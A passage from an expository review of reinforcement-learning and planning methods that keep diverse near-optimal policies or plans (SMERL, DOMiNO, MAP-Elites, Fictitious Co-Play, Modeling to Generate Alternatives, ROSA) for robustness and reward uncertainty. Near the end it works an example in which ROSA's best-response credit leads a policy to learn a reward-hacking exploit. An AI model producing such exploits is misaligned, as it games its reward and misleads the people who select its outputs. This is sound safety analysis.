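Kumar and colleagues do not claim that SMERL protects against every possible change. They define a *robustness set* of environments that it should handle. A changed environment $M'$ belongs to the set if its own best policy, $\pi^{*}_{M'}$, meets two conditions:

$$J_M(\pi^{*}_{M})-J_M(\pi^{*}_{M'})\le\varepsilon,$$

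$$p_M(\tau\mid\pi^{*}_{M'})=p_{M'}(\tau\mid\pi^{*}_{M'}).$$

The first condition requires the best policy in the new environment to have been nearly the best in training. The second requires that policy to produce the same runs, with the same probabilities, in both environments.

A fence across the lawn meets both conditions, because the best remaining route is the pavement, which scored 97 in training, and the fence doesn't affect a robot on the pavement. If roadworks close both the lawn and the pavement, the best remaining route is the ring road, which scored 80 in training, so the change fails the first condition when $\varepsilon$ is 10. Ice on every surface fails the second condition, because the robot slides whichever route it takes.

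The robustness set includes changes to the reward as well as to the environment's dynamics, the rules that decide what happens after each action. If the customer starts to charge for damage to the lawn, the pavement route may become the best even though the streets haven't changed. When only the reward changes, the second condition holds automatically, because the same policy in the same world produces the same runs. Only the first condition can fail, and for a faulty reward it requires the intended behaviour to score within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the proxy.

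Two propositions connect these environments to the policies that an agent can learn in training. Let $P_\varepsilon$ be the set of deterministic policies whose value in $M$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and let $S_{M,\varepsilon}$ be the robustness set. Proposition 1 states that the best policy for any environment in the robustness set is in $P_\varepsilon$:

$$M'\in S_{M,\varepsilon}\ \Rightarrow\ \pi^{*}_{M'}\in P_\varepsilon .$$

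This follows directly from the first condition. Proposition 2 is the converse, that every policy in $P_\varepsilon$ is the best one for some environment in the robustness set:

$$\pi\in P_\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \text{there is an } M'\in S_{M,\varepsilon}\ \text{with}\ \pi=\pi^{*}_{M'}.$$

Kumar and colleagues prove this by altering the dynamics, but a shorter proof alters only the reward. The new reward is one point whenever the agent takes the action that $\pi$ would take and zero otherwise. Then $\pi$ is the best policy, its runs are the same as before because the dynamics are unchanged, and it was near-optimal in training by assumption.

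To be ready for every change in the robustness set, an agent therefore needs every policy in $P_\varepsilon$. The proof that SMERL finds them all assumes that the environment is deterministic and that there are at least as many labels as policies in $P_\varepsilon$. The five-by-five grid, with its 70 shortest routes, would need at least 70 labels even if $\varepsilon$ were zero. A walking robot has far more near-optimal policies, yet the experiments on simulated robots used five labels. With so few labels, the agent's robustness depends on which near-optimal policies training happens to find.

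### SMERL in simulation

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated bodies. A two-legged cheetah had to reach a goal, and a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper had to move forward at a set speed. The researchers trained five policies for each body in normal conditions and repeated the training with three random seeds. They then introduced one of three disturbances: an obstacle, a brief push on one joint early in the run, or the failure of some motors for up to 100 time steps. They tried each policy for one episode in the changed environment, then ran the highest-scoring one five more times to measure its performance, since a single high score can be luck.

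SMERL did at least as well as ordinary soft actor-critic in all nine combinations of body and disturbance, and its scores fell more slowly as the disturbance grew. Under the largest disturbances, every method failed most of the tests. A version that added the diversity bonus regardless of the policy's score was less consistent than SMERL, though it did better when the walker's motors failed. A single policy trained against an adversary did better than an ordinary single policy under pushes and motor failures but worse with obstacles, perhaps because the adversary could only push the robot during training.

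The table shows how the five cheetah policies from one seed scored under pushes of different strengths. The reward is the negative of the distance to the goal, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Force of push | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
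| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 was the best in training but came fourth of five at a force of 300, where policy 4, the second best in training, came last by a wide margin. Policy 3, the worst in training, was the best at 500. A designer who kept only policy 5 would have lost a lot of performance at both forces. At 900 all five policies did badly, so the choice hardly mattered.

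The figures are noisy and come from a single seed. Policy 3 scored −133 with no push and −88 with a push of 100, though the push is unlikely to have helped. Switching policies was not always useful. In the same seed's obstacle tests, policy 5 was the best cheetah policy at every height the researchers list, as it had been in training. They also chose $\varepsilon$ and $c$ by trying several values on one of the cheetah's obstacle tests, so those tests are not fully independent.

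The theorem fits obstacles better than pushes. The agent can go around an obstacle or over it, but a push on a joint disturbs every policy to some extent, so the second condition holds only approximately. The first condition seems to matter in practice, because in the walker's push tests SMERL's score fell as the best policy under the push scored further below the optimum in the training environment. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect the method to work for local changes, such as a few new obstacles, that leave another near-optimal route open.

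### DOMiNO: adjusting the balance during training

SMERL's bonus has a fixed size, $c$, which somebody has to choose. DOMiNO, the method that Zahavy and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts the balance between score and diversity during training. It looks for $n$ policies that solve

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\neq i}\lVert\psi^{i}-\psi^{j}\rVert_2^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_i)\ge\alpha J^{*}\ \text{ for every } i,$$

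where $\psi^{i}$ is the average of the features that policy $i$ produces. Each policy contributes only its distance to the nearest other policy. If the sum counted the distances between all pairs, a set could score well by splitting into two far-apart groups of near-copies. Here a policy with an exact copy contributes nothing.

The objective leads to a simple reward. If policy $j$ is the nearest to policy $i$, then policy $i$ earns

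$$r_d^{i}(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^{i}-\psi^{j})$$

at each step. Suppose the only feature is 1 when the delivery robot is on grass and 0 otherwise, and that one policy spends 20 per cent of its time on grass and the other 5 per cent. The difference is 0.15, so the first policy earns 0.15 for each step on grass and the second loses 0.15. Both therefore move further from the other, which is why Zahavy and colleagues call the reward *repulsive*. The reward for the chess team in *Diversifying AI* is a variant of this one.

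DOMiNO then mixes this reward with the task reward:

$$r^{i}(s,a)=w_i\,r(s,a)+(1-w_i)\,r_d^{i}(s,a).$$

The weight $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a *Lagrange multiplier*, a variable that sets an adjustable penalty for breaking a constraint. If a policy scores below $\alpha J^{*}$, the algorithm raises its weight so that training puts more emphasis on the task. If the policy scores above that threshold, the algorithm lowers the weight, and training puts more emphasis on diversity. The first policy trains only on the task, and its score serves as the estimate of $J^{*}$.

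Zahavy and colleagues tested what the adjustment adds by trying other ways of combining the same two rewards. A fixed mixture produced either varied policies that scored badly or good policies that were all alike, with little in between. SMERL's rule could match DOMiNO when they tuned $c$ well, but the value that worked for ten policies produced no variety in sets of any other size.

They then trained ten policies, with $\alpha$ at 0.9, to make a simulated two-legged robot stand or walk. Its ways of standing included balancing on either leg, spreading the legs and stamping. They changed the robot's body or physics in five ways, including motor failure, and gave each policy ten trial episodes in the changed conditions. They selected the policy with the best average and ran it 40 more times. Across 20 training seeds, the selected policy did about as well as an ordinary single policy after small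 changes, and 1.5 to 2 times as well after large ones.

These ratios compare scores that all fell as the changes grew, though DOMiNO's fell more slowly. Ten trials for each of ten policies is also a lot of testing, although about 30 trials in total were enough to beat the single policy.

Zahavy and colleagues repeated the test with a different two-legged robot that had trained only on flat ground. Varied policies helped when the researchers changed the size of its legs or added pits and stumps to the ground, but made no difference on stairs.

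### How much of the gain comes from diversity

An agent that can test several policies has more chances to succeed than an agent with one, and its policies may fail in different circumstances. Suppose a change defeats each of five policies with probability one half. If the failures are independent, all five fail only about 3 per cent of the time, since $0.5^5\approx0.03$. If the policies are copies of one another, they all fail together half the time, and testing them achieves nothing. The failure rate for a real set of policies lies somewhere between these two figures.

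Both studies also ran the same trials on groups of policies trained without a diversity reward. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, five such policies outperformed a single policy in eight of the nine combinations of body and disturbance. SMERL matched or beat these five. Part of its advantage over a single policy therefore came from having several policies to try, and the rest came from training them to differ.

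Zahavy and colleagues found that having more policies did not help by itself. Ten policies trained only on the task did about as well as one, and the researchers concluded that training had found the same policy ten times. Nearly all of the gain from keeping several policies in their tests therefore came from diversity.

The two results are compatible, because ordinary training can produce some variety by accident, as it did among the three separately trained AlphaZeros. The amount probably depends on the task and the training method. Zahavy and colleagues warn that their tests are not directly comparable with Kumar and colleagues', because the simulators and the rules for ending an episode differ. They also used many more seeds, so their comparison is more reliable. Size alone evidently does not make a set of policies robust.

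In both studies the agent also needed to try its policies and have a score to judge them by. This is reasonable for a robot that can stumble safely, but less so for a vehicle that might crash on its first attempt. For the vehicle, one policy that is adequate in all conditions may be better than several specialised ones. Neither study compared its set of policies with a single policy that kept learning after the change.

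### A robot that loses a leg

The best-known physical demonstration predates both methods. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a six-legged robot that could recover from damage without first diagnosing it.

Before the robot walked, the researchers used MAP-Elites in simulation to build a map of different gaits. The behaviour descriptor was the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground, with five levels per leg. This gives $5^6=15{,}625$ cells, of which the search filled about 13,000.

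A damaged robot cannot try 13,000 gaits one by one, as SMERL tries its five policies. It uses the map to decide which ones to test:

1. The robot starts with the speeds from the simulation as its predictions, but treats them as uncertain.
2. It picks a gait whose predicted speed is high or very uncertain, walks with it for a few seconds, and measures its speed with a camera on its body.
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process updates the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar gaits. If one gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the predictions for others that rely on that leg fall too.
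4. The robot repeats these steps until it has tested a gait that is faster than 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

The researchers ran the robot 240 times, five times in each of six conditions with each of eight separately built maps. For comparison, they used a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand. The table gives median speeds for the adapted gaits.

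| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with damaged or missing legs, the robot typically found a working gait after eight trials, which took about a minute. The method also worked on a robotic arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm was tested with 14 combinations of faults and usually adapted in under 30 seconds.

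Kumar and colleagues' second condition helps explain why this works. When the robot lost its middle left leg, the best remaining gaits were those that had used it least. These gaits move the robot almost the same way with or without the leg, so their results in simulation are still a good guide to how they perform on the damaged robot.

The experiment shows that a varied collection can be useful on a real machine, but it does not isolate the effect of variety. The hand-designed gait was a single gait with no trials, and the researchers did not test a large collection of similar gaits. When they ran a standard optimisation method directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, without the map, it found no working gait. They conclude that the map helps mainly by reducing the search from 36 numbers to six. Some of the map's value may therefore come from how it organises the gaits, and not only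 from their variety.

The choice of descriptor mattered less for Cully and colleagues' robot than in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. The results were similar when the descriptor was the orientation of the robot's body, or six measurements picked at random from 63 candidates.

### Keeping behaviours that score badly in training

SMERL and DOMiNO are designed to keep only policies that score nearly as well as the best, but a large change may favour a behaviour that was poor in training. The map of gaits had no such threshold, and neither does a more recent method by Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*. They train one network that takes the desired behaviour as an input, $z$, and solves

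$$\max_{\pi_z}\ J(\pi_z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_z}[\phi(s,a)]=z .$$

The network learns to score as well as it can while its average features match $z$. If the features are the robot's speed in each direction, the designer can even choose a $z$ for walking backwards when the task rewards walking forwards. DOMiNO would exclude such a policy because its score is too low.

Grillotti and colleagues tested two versions of their method against SMERL, DOMiNO and several quality diversity algorithms, with ten seeds. The version that learns a model of its environment cleared higher hurdles than any competitor. The simpler version kept a simulated humanoid walking after its left knee had failed completely, but one of the quality diversity algorithms did better overall on that test. When gravity was altered, the simpler version could not adapt, and DOMiNO slightly outperformed the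 version that learns a model. So discarding the threshold helps with some changes but not others.

### Training with varied partners

For an agent that works with people, the changed condition is often a new partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) reports experiments in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points together for each dish they deliver. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves and far worse with a model of a human player. Two copies of one agent can settle on any convention, such as always passing on the left, and a person who passes on the right then gets in the way.

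Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* with a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They first trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself and from a different random starting point, so that the agents could develop different conventions. They saved each agent at three stages: before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. They then trained one new agent with all 96 saved versions as partners. These partners did not learn, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

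Here the training conditions vary, and the result is a single policy. It has a memory and can adjust to its partner during the game, without a separate trial stage.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent and a model of a human player together delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game. When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent with only the 32 fully trained partners, without versions from earlier in their training, the average fell to 4.7. The same change reduced the agent's average with untrained partners from 8.6 to 1.0. Also varying the training partners' network designs brought no further improvement. In an online study with 114 participants, people scored higher with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents from three other training methods, and they preferred it as a partner.

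The most useful variety therefore came from partners that played badly. A near-optimality threshold of 0.9 would have removed the half-trained and untrained partners, leaving the version that scored 4.7. The threshold makes sense for policies an agent will use, but not for a collection meant to represent the people the agent might meet.

Training agents in several conventions can also help them work with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method for doing this. In its *Overcooked* user study, CoMeDi was the only method whose average score with people exceeded the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, although the statistical evidence was modest ($p=0.045$). A variant that only made the conventions as incompatible as possible did not exceed that score. The convention that ordinary self-play finds worked well in only half of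 the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

Even a large pool of partners can lack behaviours that the reward discourages. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Partners trained on the game's reward all learn to make onion soup, however much their conventions differ. A person who dislikes onions may fetch only tomatoes, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent then spoils the tomato soup. The paper proposes adding partners that prefer tomatoes, even though they score fewer points, because the game's reward does not reflect what the person wants to cook.

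## The case from reward uncertainty: keeping several policies because the reward may be wrong

In the example of the cook who wants tomato soup, the kitchen works exactly as it did in training and only the reward is wrong, unlike in the examples of the fenced lawn and the missing leg. A designer who suspects that the reward is wrong but doesn't know how could train several policies that all score well on it and choose between them later, hoping that one also does well on whatever the reward leaves out. Operations researchers, who use mathematical models to plan things such as land use and power supply, were making this argument by 1982.

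### What a planning model leaves out

Planners can rarely write down everything that matters. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, note that some issues are qualitative, some are unknown, and decision-makers do not reveal others to the analyst. Sinha (2024), in *Diverse Solutions in Energy System Optimization*, gives the example of a least-cost energy plan that relies on nuclear power, which the public may not accept. The model omits public acceptance because it is hard to express as an equation.

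Brill and colleagues add that a model often has many solutions that score nearly the same but involve drastically different decisions. Some of these may be much better than others on issues the model omits. They therefore want the model to produce a few solutions that meet set targets for the written objectives but differ as much as possible in the decisions they involve. Planners can then choose between them using knowledge left out of the model. For trained agents, the written objectives correspond to a proxy reward, the targets to a near-optimality threshold, and the planners' choice to a selection step.

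### Hop, Skip and Jump

Brill and colleagues called their method Hop, Skip and Jump. DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2019), in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, describe it in six steps, which for a model that minimises cost are as follows:

1. Solve the model in the ordinary way and note the lowest cost.
2. Choose some slack, meaning the extra cost that would be acceptable, such as 2 per cent.
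3. Add a constraint that the cost may not exceed the lowest cost plus the slack.
4. Replace the objective. The model no longer minimises cost, and instead minimises the use of everything that earlier solutions used.
5. Solve the new problem, update the list of things already used, and repeat.
6. Stop when the solutions no longer change much.

Steps 3 and 4 turn the model into

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \sum_{k\in K}x_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\le T,$$

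where $x_k$ is the amount of item $k$ in the plan, $K$ lists the items that earlier solutions used, $f$ is the cost, $T$ is the cost limit, and $X$ contains every plan that satisfies the model's original constraints.

Willis and Petraglia (1987), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, apply the method to the economist George Stigler's problem of finding the cheapest combination of 77 foods that supplies enough of nine nutrients. The cheapest diet costs 10.86 cents a day at 1939 prices and consists of wheat flour, beef liver, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. It contains few foods because the objective, like the value of a policy, is linear and has an optimum at a corner of the feasible set. With nine nutrient constraints, a corner contains at most nine foods.

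With 2 per cent slack, the first alternative replaces the liver with evaporated milk and lard, but 9.30 of its 11.07 cents still go on foods from the cheapest diet. With 10 per cent slack, the first alternative also drops the beans and adds corn meal, and only 5.92 of its 11.90 cents go on the original foods. Avoiding all five original foods raises the cost by 40 per cent. Later alternatives add little that is new. With 2 per cent slack, 95 per cent of the sixth alternative's cost goes on foods that had already appeared.

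The model's main omission is taste. Willis and Petraglia point out that taste matters even to a school or prison that cares only about cost and nutrition, because people throw away food they do not want and miss the nutrients counted in the model. Omitting an issue can therefore worsen results on the objectives that the model does include.

### Alternative plans for American energy

DeCarolis and colleagues used the method on a simplified model of electricity supply and passenger cars in the United States from 2015 to 2050. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent by 2050 raised the model's total cost by about 0.4 per cent, and an 80 per cent cut raised it by about 1.9 per cent. They kept the 40 per cent requirement and ran four rounds of Hop, Skip and Jump at each of four levels of slack, from 1 to 10 per cent.

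One of the 16 resulting plans cut emissions by 63 per cent and cost only 0.6 per cent more than the cheapest plan with a 40 per cent cut. It relied mainly on wind, nuclear power and coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide. Ordinary optimisation would not have searched for such a plan, because the model's objective included no benefit from cutting emissions further than required.

The researchers had first compared two ways of measuring what earlier plans had used. One counted how many earlier plans included each technology, and the other added up each technology's share of supply. The counting method produced a set of plans that used more technologies overall and was more diverse by that measure, but every plan emitted exactly as much as the limit allowed. The method based on shares produced plans with emissions between 16 and 60 per cent of the 2015 level, and emissions were the outcome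 the researchers most wanted to explore.

Another limit of the method is that four rounds of looking for something different missed an affordable plan with plenty of solar power. Solar panels appeared in only two of the 16 plans, both with 10 per cent slack, and supplied 9 per cent of electricity. When DeCarolis and colleagues changed the objective to favour solar panels and plug-in cars, they found a plan with only 2 per cent slack in which solar supplied 18 per cent.

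Conclusions drawn from what a set of solutions has in common can mislead, because they may depend on how much slack is allowed. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) recommends looking for "must-avoids", investments that no near-optimal solution includes, but solar panels would have looked like a must-avoid at 2 per cent slack.

### Plans for a user whose preferences are unknown

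Researchers in automated planning, where a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, face a similar problem when they do not know what the user wants. *Generating diverse plans to handle unknown and partially known user preferences* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2012) proposes giving the user a small set of plans to choose from. The user's preferences become known after the program has made the plans but before anyone carries one out.

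If the program knows nothing about the preferences, Nguyen and colleagues make the plans as different as possible. One of their measures compares the actions in two plans:

$$\delta(p,p')=1-\frac{|A(p)\cap A(p')|}{|A(p)\cup A(p')|},$$

where $A(p)$ is the set of actions in plan $p$. Two plans with three actions each, two of them shared, are at a distance of 0.5. Other versions compare the states that the plans pass through, or the way that one action makes the next possible.

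The approach assumes that a user is less likely to value two plans equally if they differ in these respects. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with five plans, of which the user ranks two first, two second and one last. The chance that a pair includes a favourite is 1/2 if the program picks two plans of the same rank and 3/4 if it picks two of different ranks. However, picking any two plans at random already gives a chance of 7/10, because a random pair usually differs in rank, so in this example random choice provides most of the benefit.

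Sometimes the program knows a little more. A business traveller may care more about the length of a flight than its price without being able to say how much an hour is worth. Nguyen and colleagues represent this as a probability distribution $h(w)$ over the possible weights $w$, and score a set of plans $P$ by

$$\int h(w)\,\min_{p\in P}V(p,w)\,dw,$$

where $V(p,w)$ is the cost of plan $p$ to a user with weights $w$. This is the average cost to the user if they always choose the best plan in the set. The formula contains no measure of diversity. It favours a varied set only if different users would want different plans.

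*Multiple Plans are Better than One* proposes finding a small, diverse set of policies for environments that involve chance. Each policy should be near-optimal on the known objective, and the set should be diverse because that objective captures only part of what people want.

### What a set is worth when there are two possible rewards

A small example shows why keeping several policies helps. A designer has two candidate rewards and believes reward 1 is correct with probability 0.6 and reward 2 with probability 0.4. Policy A earns 10 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2, and policy B does the reverse. Policy C is a compromise that earns 6.5 under either.

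| Choice | If reward 1 is correct | If reward 2 is correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Always B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| A or B on a fair coin toss | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Keep A and B, then pick the right one | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Keeping both policies and choosing between them at random is worse than always using A. If the agent uses A with probability $q$, its expected value is $6q+4(1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is 1. For any number of policies and rewards, the expected value of a mixture is an average of its members' expected values, so it cannot exceed the best of them.

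The whole expected gain therefore comes from the selection step. With a perfect choice, the set of A and B is worth 10, which is 4 more than A alone and 3.5 more than C. If the choice is right with probability $c$, whichever reward is correct, the set is worth $10c$, so it beats A only if $c$ is above 0.6 and C only if $c$ is above 0.65. Finding out which reward is correct may also reduce the payoff, and if it does so by more than 3.5, C is the better choice.

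Mixing can still help a designer who cares about the worst case. A and B each risk scoring 0, whereas the coin toss averages 5 under either reward. C is better still because it guarantees 6.5, but if the best available compromise scored only 4, the coin toss would be better. The coin toss's average holds only over many runs, so an agent that acts once still has an even chance of scoring 0.

For the delivery robot, by contrast, keeping both routes adds little. Suppose the designer thinks there is an even chance that the customer would deduct 30 points for crossing the lawn. The lawn route is then worth 100 or 70, an average of 85, and the pavement route is worth 97 either way. Keeping both routes and always picking the better one would be worth 98.5 on average, only 1.5 more than always taking the pavement. In general, if the reward can only be wrong by leaving out penalties, and one policy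 within $\varepsilon$ of the best proxy score is sure to avoid them all, then keeping further policies can add at most $\varepsilon$ to the value of using that policy alone.

But the designer needs to know which policy is safe. A designer who has thought of the grass can send the robot along the pavement. A set of routes is more useful to a designer who hasn't thought of it, provided that somebody notices the grass when they see the routes side by side.

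### ROSA: training for the best of several answers

In June 2026, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of uncertainty into the training objective. They consider tasks in which an agent receives one input and gives one response, as when a language model answers a question. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), draws $n$ responses from the policy and scores them with a probability distribution $\rho$ over rewards instead of a single reward. In its main version, the objective for a given input is

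$$J_{\text{ROSA}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\Bigl[\max_{1\le i\le n}R(Y_i)\Bigr].$$

Under each possible reward, only the best of the $n$ responses counts. Nguyen and colleagues scored a set of plans on the same principle, but they searched for the plans directly. ROSA instead trains one policy that produces a varied set of responses when sampled repeatedly.

To improve the policy, the algorithm asks how much worse the group would be without each response:

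$$A_i=\sum_k \alpha_k\Bigl(\max_{j}R_k(Y_j)-\max_{j\ne i}R_k(Y_j)\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the probability of reward $R_k$. If the two responses drawn are A and B from the example above, A gets a credit of $0.6\times10=6$ and B gets $0.4\times10=4$. If both are A, each gets zero, because the other would have earned just as much. A second copy is worth nothing, so a policy that always responds in the same way wastes its extra draws.

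Suppose the policy draws two responses and picks A with probability $q$ each time. The objective is

$$10\left[0.6\left(1-(1-q)^2\right)+0.4\left(1-q^2\right)\right].$$

The first term in round brackets is the chance of drawing A at least once, and the second is the chance of drawing B at least once. Always choosing A gives 6, and the maximum is 7.6, at $q=0.6$. The best policy is therefore *stochastic*, meaning it chooses at random.

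This result requires both an uncertain reward and credit for the best response drawn. If the reward is known, always giving the highest-reward response is optimal, however many responses are drawn. If the reward is uncertain but credit is given for the average response, the objective is the ordinary expected value, and always choosing A is again optimal.

Proposition 4.2 in the paper gives the best policy for any number of rewards, provided that each one pays for exactly one response and that no two pay for the same one. Number the rewards from most to least probable, and let $u_i=(1/\alpha_i)^{1/(n-1)}$, which is larger for less probable rewards. For each reward that the policy covers, its chance of giving the matching response should be

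$$p_i=1-(k-1)\,\frac{u_i}{u_1+\dots+u_k}.$$

Here $k$, the number of rewards covered, is the largest value for which $p_k$ is positive. For A and B with two draws, the formula gives $1-\frac{1/0.6}{1/0.6+1/0.4}=0.6$, as before. With more draws, the policy moves towards an even split. If all the rewards are equally likely, the split is even whenever there are two or more draws.

The formula can leave out a reward. If three rewards have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it assigns zero probability to the response for the third when the policy draws two or three responses, and about 11 per cent on each draw when the policy draws four. The number of draws therefore matters a great deal to a designer who wants insurance against an unlikely reward.

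GX-Chen and colleagues say that their method achieves diversity without sacrificing expected reward. This is true if the rewards are equally likely, because every rewarded response then has the same expected value, but it is not true for A and B. The 60/40 mixture from the table earns 7.6 with two draws, but only 5.2 if the agent acts on a single draw, compared with 6 for always choosing A.

Adding C to the example widens the gap. The best policy for two draws then chooses A about 45 per cent of the time, B 26 per cent and C 29 per cent, which raises the objective to 7.8. A single draw from this policy earns about 5.6, whereas always choosing C would earn 6.5.

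### Why GX-Chen and colleagues reject entropy and diversity bonuses

One simpler way to make a policy's responses vary is to add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the choice is. The best policy under this bonus gives every possible response some of the time, including terrible ones. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' demonstrations, a policy had to choose a number that would score well under six rewards, which often disagreed. Training with a large entropy bonus spread the choices over numbers that were bad under all six, whereas ROSA concentrated them on numbers that at least one reward favoured, roughly in proportion to each reward's weight.

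Another option is to multiply the reward for each response by its average distance from the others. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this can rank a bad policy above a good one. Suppose response A is right and earns a reward of 1, response C is wrong and earns 0, and any two different responses are at a distance of 1. With two draws, a right response scores only if the other is wrong. A policy that gives A and C equally often therefore has an average score per response of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, while a policy that gives A 95 per cent of the time scores only $0.95\times0.05\approx0.05$, although it is wrong one-tenth as often. Adding a distance bonus to the reward instead of multiplying can reduce the problem, but the result then depends heavily on the size of the bonus, as it did when Zahavy and colleagues tried fixed mixtures of reward and diversity bonus on simulated robots.

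The criticism applies less to SMERL and DOMiNO. They too may rank a more varied policy above a higher-scoring one, but their near-optimality thresholds limit the loss of score to the gap that the designer allowed. ROSA similarly ranks the 60/40 mixture of A and B above always choosing A, but it gives a response credit only if that response is the best one under some possible reward, not merely for being unusual.

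GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, with equally likely rewards, the even split is optimal for other scoring rules besides the maximum, including any in which each additional correct response raises the score, but by less than the one before. They tested one such rule, which they call Softmax. It scores a pair of responses 0.73 if one is correct and 1 if both are.

### Opposite preferences and answers of different lengths

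In their first language-model experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a very small model to produce sequences of numbers. One reward was positive when every number had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and negative when every number had the opposite parity. The other reward was the negative of the first. The two average to zero for every answer, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to produce both kinds of sequence, and a single answer then had about a 50 per cent chance of satisfying whichever reward the test applied.

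The researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on mathematical problems with four rewards. Each reward required a correct answer with a length in a different range, the shortest under 400 characters and the longest over 4,000. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved just as many problems.

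The published examples show that this variety can be rather superficial. For a simple sum with complex numbers, the short answer is 196 characters long and the long one is 4,245, much of it repeating the same two steps or listing uses of complex numbers. The model was rewarded for longer answers rather than better explanations, so it learned to write longer answers.

### A test with eight unreliable judges

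In their most relevant experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma with a reward that was partly wrong. Each mathematical problem had eight automatic judges, each with its own target answer, and a judge gave a reward of 1 to a response that matched its target. In separate training runs, 6, 3 or 1 of the eight judges had the correct target, and the model was given no information about which judges those were.

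They compared ROSA with ordinary policy gradient training, which averages the judges' rewards, and with two pessimistic ensembles, which give a response a high reward only if the judges broadly agree that it is good. One ensemble used the lowest of the eight rewards, and the other used the mean minus the standard deviation. ROSA was more robust to wrong judges than all three. Models trained with ROSA also had a higher pass@k on the 2025 AIME competition, which was not part of their training.

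The comparison with ordinary training is useful, but the test was very unfavourable to the pessimistic methods. If a wrong judge's target is never the correct answer, no response can satisfy all eight judges, so the lowest reward is always zero and a model cannot learn from it. The other pessimistic method subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. It works with six correct judges, where the right answer scores about 0.32. With three, the right answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so it scores about −0.11, below the zero given to an answer that every judge rejects. Pessimism makes more sense when most judges recognise a good answer and a few may reward a bad one.

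The formula for the best policy also shows how ROSA handles wrong judges. Suppose six judges accept the right answer and the other two each accept a different wrong one. The right answer then has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one has 0.125. With two draws, the ideal ROSA policy gives the right answer on each draw with a probability of about 85 per cent. With eight draws, that probability falls to 44 per cent, because the policy can cover the wrong answers too and still be likely to give the right one at least once. A trained model may do better than this, since it can learn the pattern behind correct mathematics more easily than a set of arbitrary wrong answers.

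### What ROSA requires

ROSA depends on having a usable distribution over rewards. This can come from a group of judges, a list of styles that different users might like, or *inverse reward design*, which treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence about the one they intended. But if nobody has thought of the grass, none of the rewards in the distribution will penalise crossing it, and nothing will lead ROSA to produce the pavement route. Hop, Skip and Jump does not need a distribution over rewards, which is why Brill and colleagues could offer it for issues that are still unknown. It relies on the hope that solutions which differ in their decisions will also differ on the missing issue. The solar panel example showed that a search for different solutions can still overlook an important one.

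ROSA also assumes that only the best of several responses counts. This suits a programmer who can test ten suggestions and keep the one that works, but not a robot that has to act on its first decision.

Crediting the best response is optimistic and can be dangerous if one of the possible rewards is open to reward hacking. Suppose a reward with probability 0.1 gives 100 for some exploit, while all the others give at most 10. Under ROSA, the exploit is worth $0.1\times100=10$, and the best response to the other rewards is worth at most $0.9\times10=9$. The policy will therefore learn to produce the exploit at least some of the time, and whoever chooses between its responses must recognise and reject it.

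## The case from detection: comparing policies to find faults in the reward

If a person can tell that one of two high-scoring policies is bad, they have also found a fault in the reward, because a reward that measured everything they care about would have given that policy a lower score. The designer can then correct the reward and train again, instead of just picking the other policy.

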